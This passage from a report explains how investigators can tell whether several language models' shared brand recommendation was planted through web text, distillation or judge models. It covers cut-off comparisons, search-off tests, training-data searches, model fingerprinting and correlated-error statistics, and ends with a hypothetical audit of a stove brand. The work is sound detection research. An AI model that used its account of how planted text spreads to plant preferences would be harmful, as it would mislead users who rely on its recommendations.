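| 1.1 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 20.9 |

Real developers also train on human-written text and other data without the shift, which would tend to keep λ below 1. The weak transfer between Pythia and Olmo also suggests a λ below 1 for preferences hidden in unrelated data. A preference stated openly in the copied answers should transfer better, and DPO might strengthen it, as it did for some of the brands that models already tended to recommend. If λ were 0.5 and planted text kept one model's shift at 20 points, the other three would settle at 4 points. Their shifts would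 return to zero once new versions of the first model no longer learned from that text.

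## Tests for a shared bias and its source

If every model has the same bias, comparing the models with one another can't reveal it. Suppose a brand deserves a share q of recommendations, every model adds the same bias b, and model i also has a deviation eᵢ of its own:

share recommended by model i = q + b + eᵢ

Subtracting one model's share from another's cancels out both the deserved share and the bias, leaving only the difference between the models' individual errors, e₁ − e₂. If twelve models all recommend a brand 30% of the time, the brand may deserve 30%, or it may deserve nothing and the bias may account for all 30 points.

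For factual claims, researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key by checking whether models contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true one as well. The check detects these 6 shared errors but misses the other 4. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. The check would mostly miss a planted preference, because a model that always prefers the same brand doesn't contradict itself.

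### References from outside the panel

Investigators therefore need a reference that the suspected text can't have influenced, such as human answers that people didn't take from a chatbot. The student word lists that Parikh used qualify because they date from around 2004. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, object to collecting human answers by giving people the model's own instructions, since this shapes what they produce. They instead compared the sentences that models picked from texts with those that readers marked. On a scale where 0 means chance, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024, 0.178 between two from 2026, and about 0.041 among readers. The size of the gap depended on the procedure, but the models still agreed more than the readers did. Human answers are a weaker reference for an obscure brand, because most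 people may never have heard of it, however good it is.

Models trained before the text appeared provide another comparison. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) used 26 versions of ChronoGPT-Instruct, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, with training text ending on the last day of that year. It also used 12 versions of a similar model, DatedGPT-Instruct. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checked that no later knowledge had leaked into ChronoGPT-Instruct. Of its versions' 83 answers about US presidents from within their training periods, 67 were correct, and no version correctly named a later president or event. These models have only about 1.5 billion weights, so they may know nothing about a small brand. Older commercial models would be a closer match, but Parikh points out that outsiders can no longer test a model once the company withdraws it. Investigators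 then depend on saved answers.

A model trained on different data would also help, although such models are hard to find because so many training datasets draw on Common Crawl. Facts about the product, such as independent test results, can show whether a recommendation is sound but not why the models make it.

### Comparing answers before and after a training cut-off

A model's training cut-off is the date at which its training text ends. If planted text caused a preference, the preference should appear only in models whose cut-off is later than the text. The test has four steps:

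1. Find the earliest page that contains the suspected text.
2. From each developer, choose one model with a cut-off before that date and one with a cut-off after it.
3. Ask both models about the suspected brand and about similar brands that the text doesn't mention.
4. Subtract the change in the similar brands from the change in the suspected one.

effect = (brand after − brand before) − (controls after − controls before)

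If the brand rises from 1% to 7% of recommendations and the control brands rise from 2% to 4% on average, the effect is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The controls account for changes that would help any small brand, such as a new model's tendency to recommend less obvious brands.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applied the method to seven models' readings of company earnings calls from 2024. DeepSeek and Qwen had cut-offs that year, and the other five models, whose exposure to the calls didn't change, served as controls. A score comparing DeepSeek with the consensus of all seven rose from 0.457 before its cut-off to 0.485 after. According to the study, this change alone proves little, because the calls themselves may have changed late in the year.

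Controls can also prevent a wrong conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's research ideas with papers from before and after the model's March 2026 cut-off. The citations matched the later papers better in all 16 comparisons, although the model could not have read them. Human-written papers shifted the same way, so the difference came from the papers, not the model.

Uncertain cut-off dates are a serious weakness. Three of the four models from 2026 in *IdeaTaste* have no published cut-off. Published cut-offs may also be misleading. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that OpenAI declared a cut-off of July 2024 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, while tests of the model's knowledge suggested September 2023 and the model's own output gave September 2021. If investigators put a model on the wrong side of the date, the measured effect shrinks.

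Information that circulates early has the same result. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested how well models ranked possible drug targets for clinical trials. The models' scores barely changed after the cut-off (by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to +0.021). According to the study, approximate cut-offs could hide a drop, as could trials that companies announced before the cut-off but started after it. A brand's ordinary publicity may likewise begin before the planted pages appear.

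False alarms are likely too. A brand that improves its product earns genuine praise, which reaches newer models at the same time as any planted text. Developers also change their post-training with each release, and DPO can shift recommendations without any new text about the brand. Control brands with a similar specialist reputation reduce false alarms from these training changes but don't eliminate them.

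### Switching retrieval off

To find out whether a recommendation comes from memory or from the web, investigators can ask the same question with search on and off, and save every page the system retrieves. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) ran such a control for wireless earbuds. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered 100 times without documents, and neither ever put the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3 in its top two. If either model recommends these earbuds when given documents, the documents are the likely reason.

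A model that never recommends the earbuds in a test may still have a weak preference for them. If it recommended them 3% of the time, it would have a 4.8% chance of never doing so in 100 attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰). To rule out a rate of 1% with similar confidence, investigators would need about 300 answers.

Some products don't let users turn search off. For these, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) attributes a recommendation to the model's memory if none of the retrieved pages support the brand. This test requires a full list of the retrieved pages, but a product may show only the ones it cites.

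The test also assumes that turning search off works. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) turned off reasoning for every request, but 0.76% of the responses still included it. Search settings could fail in the same way. A question about the previous day's news would show whether a system is still searching.

If the brand disappears when search is off, retrieval is the likely cause, but models may also give more generic advice without search, in which case control brands would disappear too. If the brand remains, the model learned the preference in training, but the test doesn't show at which stage.

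### Searching training data and tracing influence

Outsiders can't search most commercial training data, but they can search open collections built from the same public crawl. For the brand and each control brand, they would record the date, website and exact wording of every page that mentions the name. Many nearly identical recommendations on unrelated comment pages, all posted within the same few weeks, would suggest a campaign. Independent reviews usually differ in wording and build up over a longer period.

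Finding a page that recommends a brand doesn't show that the page influenced a model. Investigators can estimate its influence with methods such as TrackStar and MAGIC, which Brazilek and colleagues used on Wikipedia edits. The comparison texts should include other writers' recommendations of the same brand, or the method may only identify text on the right subject. A document's rank depends partly on the order of the training data, so Brazilek and colleagues treated a rank as reliable only if it recurred in a substantial share of their runs.

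The strongest version of this test is to train an open model twice, once with the suspected pages and once without, and compare the two models' recommendations. Parikh proposes a similar experiment to find out whether a few made-up examples taught Olmo 3 the word "serendipity".

All of this assumes that the open collections resemble the closed ones, so a page found in an open collection is only a possible source of a commercial model's preference. If a search finds nothing, the preference may still have come from a judge model or another model's outputs.

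### Tracing ancestry from one-word answers

A model that learned a preference from another model may have picked up other habits from it, which simple questions can reveal. Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages and collected up to 30 one-word answers to each. Collecting all 326,047 responses cost $34.44.

To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

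JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Here P and Q are the shares of each answer from the two models, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If one model always says 42 and the other says 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is 0.31.

Averaged over all tasks and languages, the typical divergence was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. A model's closest match came from its own family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

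Surprisingly, Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, had a divergence of only 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the same as a typical model's divergence from itself. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, but that model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, so heavy later training can hide a model's ancestry.

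When Bruckner set the threshold so that false matches and missed matches were equally frequent, the test identified 7.3% of pairs of different models as the same model. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so about five pairs would match falsely at that threshold. Hosting companies can also run the same model in different ways. In 10 of 34 comparisons between hosts, answers from what should have been the same model differed enough to suggest two different models.

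### Similarity doesn't identify the route

Even a real similarity can have several causes. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and compared each model's 20 most probable next tokens. The score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Two lists with ten tokens in common would score 10/30, or 0.33. The study then subtracted the same two models' score on mismatched sentences, to remove overlap from tokens that are common everywhere.

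| Relationship between the models | Average score after subtraction |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.33 |
| Same family, different sizes | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.25 |
| No known relationship | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their training data were as similar as a model and its own fine-tuned version. Their similarity score of 0.35 comes from just three pairs of Pythia models, but models that other groups had trained on the same data gave a similar result. A high score could therefore mean that two developers used the same web crawl or that one built on the other's model.

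Wu and colleagues also tested five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on outputs from its R1 model. The method ranked the true starting model first among 33 candidates in one case and second in the other four. It is better at finding a group of related models than at identifying which of them was the starting model.

Tests give clearer answers with more access to the models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares weights and can tell a fine-tuned descendant from a model trained on another model's outputs, but it can't show which of two related models came first. *Stemma* (2026) needs token probabilities from the original model but only text from the suspected copy. A developer could therefore test a competitor's model against its own, but outsiders usually couldn't if both models are closed.

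Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that distilled models kept distinctive patterns in their text, although these became harder to identify as the wording and style changed. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that the similarity of models' outputs is not always a reliable test of whether the models are independent. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), most existing methods use thresholds chosen by experience, with no guarantee on their error rate. An audit's fingerprint questions should also leave out the brands under investigation, so that the shared recommendation being explained is not also counted as evidence of a common origin.

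### Why twelve agreeing models are not twelve witnesses

When models make related errors, each additional model provides less new information. Suppose the errors of n models have the same variance σ² and every pair correlates at ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the models were independent, it would be σ²/n. The effective number of independent models is the number whose average would have the same variance as the real group's:

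effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For twelve models with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Average correlation | 3 models | 12 models | 100 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

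A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence when the models' errors are correlated. As a rough illustration, suppose each model is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If twelve independent models agree, the odds in favour of their answer are about 26,000 to 1 (the twelfth power of 0.7/0.3). If the twelve models provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, the odds are about 5 to 1.

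Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had also labelled. The models' errors, measured against the majority human label, had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of independent models with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

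Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each example, and found that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer categories. Because this measure comes from people, it avoids a weakness of item response theory, in which a question can be rated as hard because all the models share an error. However, some examples may be hard for models but easy for people, so Kohli's method could understate the role of difficulty.

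Adding models from new families to a panel of judges helps more than adding versions of the same model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

The formula is limited when preferences are planted, because a larger or more independent group averages out the individual deviations eᵢ in the equation at the start of this section but does not shrink the shared bias b. Twelve models might count as twelve independent witnesses on every other topic and still share one planted preference.

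### An audit of an obscure brand

Suppose investigators single out Brand X, a little-known maker of camping stoves, because several developers' newest models have begun to recommend it. Among 1,000 small brands, some will always be recommended much more often by chance, so the answers that raised the suspicion can't also confirm it. The investigators need new answers. Before collecting them, they should specify in writing, as Żatuchin did, which results would support their prediction, which would contradict it and which would be inconclusive.

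They would then collect:

- answers from six developers, with one model from each before and one after the first suspicious page;
- the same answers for 19 other small stove makers with a similar reputation;
- 400 answers per model with search off and 400 with search on, in several wordings and with the retrieved pages saved;
- answers from open base models and from the versions that followed each later stage of training;
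- independent stove tests, launch dates and figures for public interest in each brand;
- dated web pages that mention the brands, and one-word fingerprints of all the models.

The investigators must also count names consistently. Malthouse and colleagues grouped each brand's abbreviations, spelling variants and product lines under one name, and counted each brand only once per list. Without the grouping, a new product name could look like a new brand.

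Suppose the results with search off, which are invented for illustration, are as follows.

| | Older models | Newer models | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand X | 0.5% | 6.5% | +6 |
| Average of 19 control brands | 2% | 3% | +1 |

Brand X has gained 5 points more than the controls, and the rise appears in models from five of the six developers. Whether this is surprising depends on the null model.

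One null model treats the developers' updates as independent. If a control brand rises as much as Brand X in 5% of updates, a given brand has about a 2 in a million chance of rising that much with at least five of six developers. But the updates may not be independent, because all six developers' models could have been trained on data reflecting the same change in the market.

A second null model allows for public interest and independent test results leading all the language models to recommend a brand more often. The investigators would use the control brands to estimate how strongly these factors affect recommendations. If the factors predict 5 points of a 6-point rise for Brand X, only 1 point remains to be explained. A third null model also allows for correlated changes among language models that share a base model, teacher or judge. In that case, five developers might provide little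 more evidence than two.

Jo and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison. They advise researchers to decide from theory, not the data, which causes of agreement a null model may account for, and then to test several reasonable null models. Researchers can defend a conclusion that holds under all of them, and should look for the reason if it doesn't. For Brand X, investigators must not estimate the brand's appeal from the models' own recommendations, because any planted preference would then count as appeal and disappear from the results. They should also be careful about using public interest to explain agreement, since a campaign could have raised it.

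Parikh's search for unusually similar pairs in the one-word census shows how much the choice of null model can matter. The final test found none, but a simpler test had flagged 259 pairs, and a test that corrected only for how often each model avoids the most common answer had flagged 515.

Jo and colleagues also recommend a varied group of models. Investigators would repeat the analysis with only the leading models, with each developer left out in turn, and with small open models added. If the preference looks ordinary among the leading models but unusual once the small open models are added, the leading models probably share a cause for it.

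| Explanation | With search off | When the preference appears | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Remains | After a better product or good independent tests | Most capable models, including any trained on separate data |
| Retrieval | Disappears | Within days of a change to the web pages | Systems that retrieve the same pages |
| Shared crawl | Remains | Once a model's cut-off passes the date of the pages | Several developers' base models |
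| Distillation | Remains | In the teacher first, then in its students | Students after later training, but not their base models |

These patterns can overlap. Honest reviews reach models through a shared crawl too, so a preference based on quality and one caused by planted text may appear at the same time. Independent tests and the wording of the pages would help separate them. A common judge model can look like distillation, because both add the preference after pretraining. A teacher's answers can also give a base model the preference through its web data, which would look like the effect of a shared crawl. Fingerprints could narrow the possibilities, but only the developers' training records could confirm which judge or teacher they used.

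### Making models less likely to fail together

Giving better models more weight in the vote does little to solve the problem. The weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Changing which models vote helps more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, groups that mixed leading models with openly available ones provided the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes of the combinations tested.

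A more ambitious approach is to train models that rarely all fail on the same case. In November 2026, Cohen and colleagues asked whether a developer with a single dataset could produce several accurate models that fail together no more often than models trained on separate datasets. They call this property monoculture robustness.

Sometimes a model fails because the dataset is at fault, for example because it contains nobody from a small group. At other times the data are adequate, but random choices during training lead to a bad result. Training again on the same data can help only in the second case.

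Cohen and colleagues proved that repeated training works for replicable learning methods. A method is replicable if, with its random choices fixed, it almost always produces the same model from different samples of the same population. Because the sample hardly affects the result, the model depends mostly on the random choices, and new random choices give each model a separate chance to be right. The probability that all the models fail on the same case therefore shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

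When the dataset causes the problem, more data is the only general remedy. In the earlier example, a sample had a 37% chance of missing a small group. Making the sample t times as large lowers that chance to about e⁻ᵗ. Reducing it to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid this kind of increase in data.

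The proofs concern yes-or-no classification, so they don't directly apply to language models that write text. Retraining on the same crawl would also offer little protection against a planted preference, since every new model would see the same planted pages. Dividing the crawl among several models would help only if the planted text were rare. With 1,345 copies, as in the earlier example of a shared crawl, four models each given a random quarter would still see about 336 copies each. To avoid the preference, at least some of the models would need text from sources the campaign hadn't reached.
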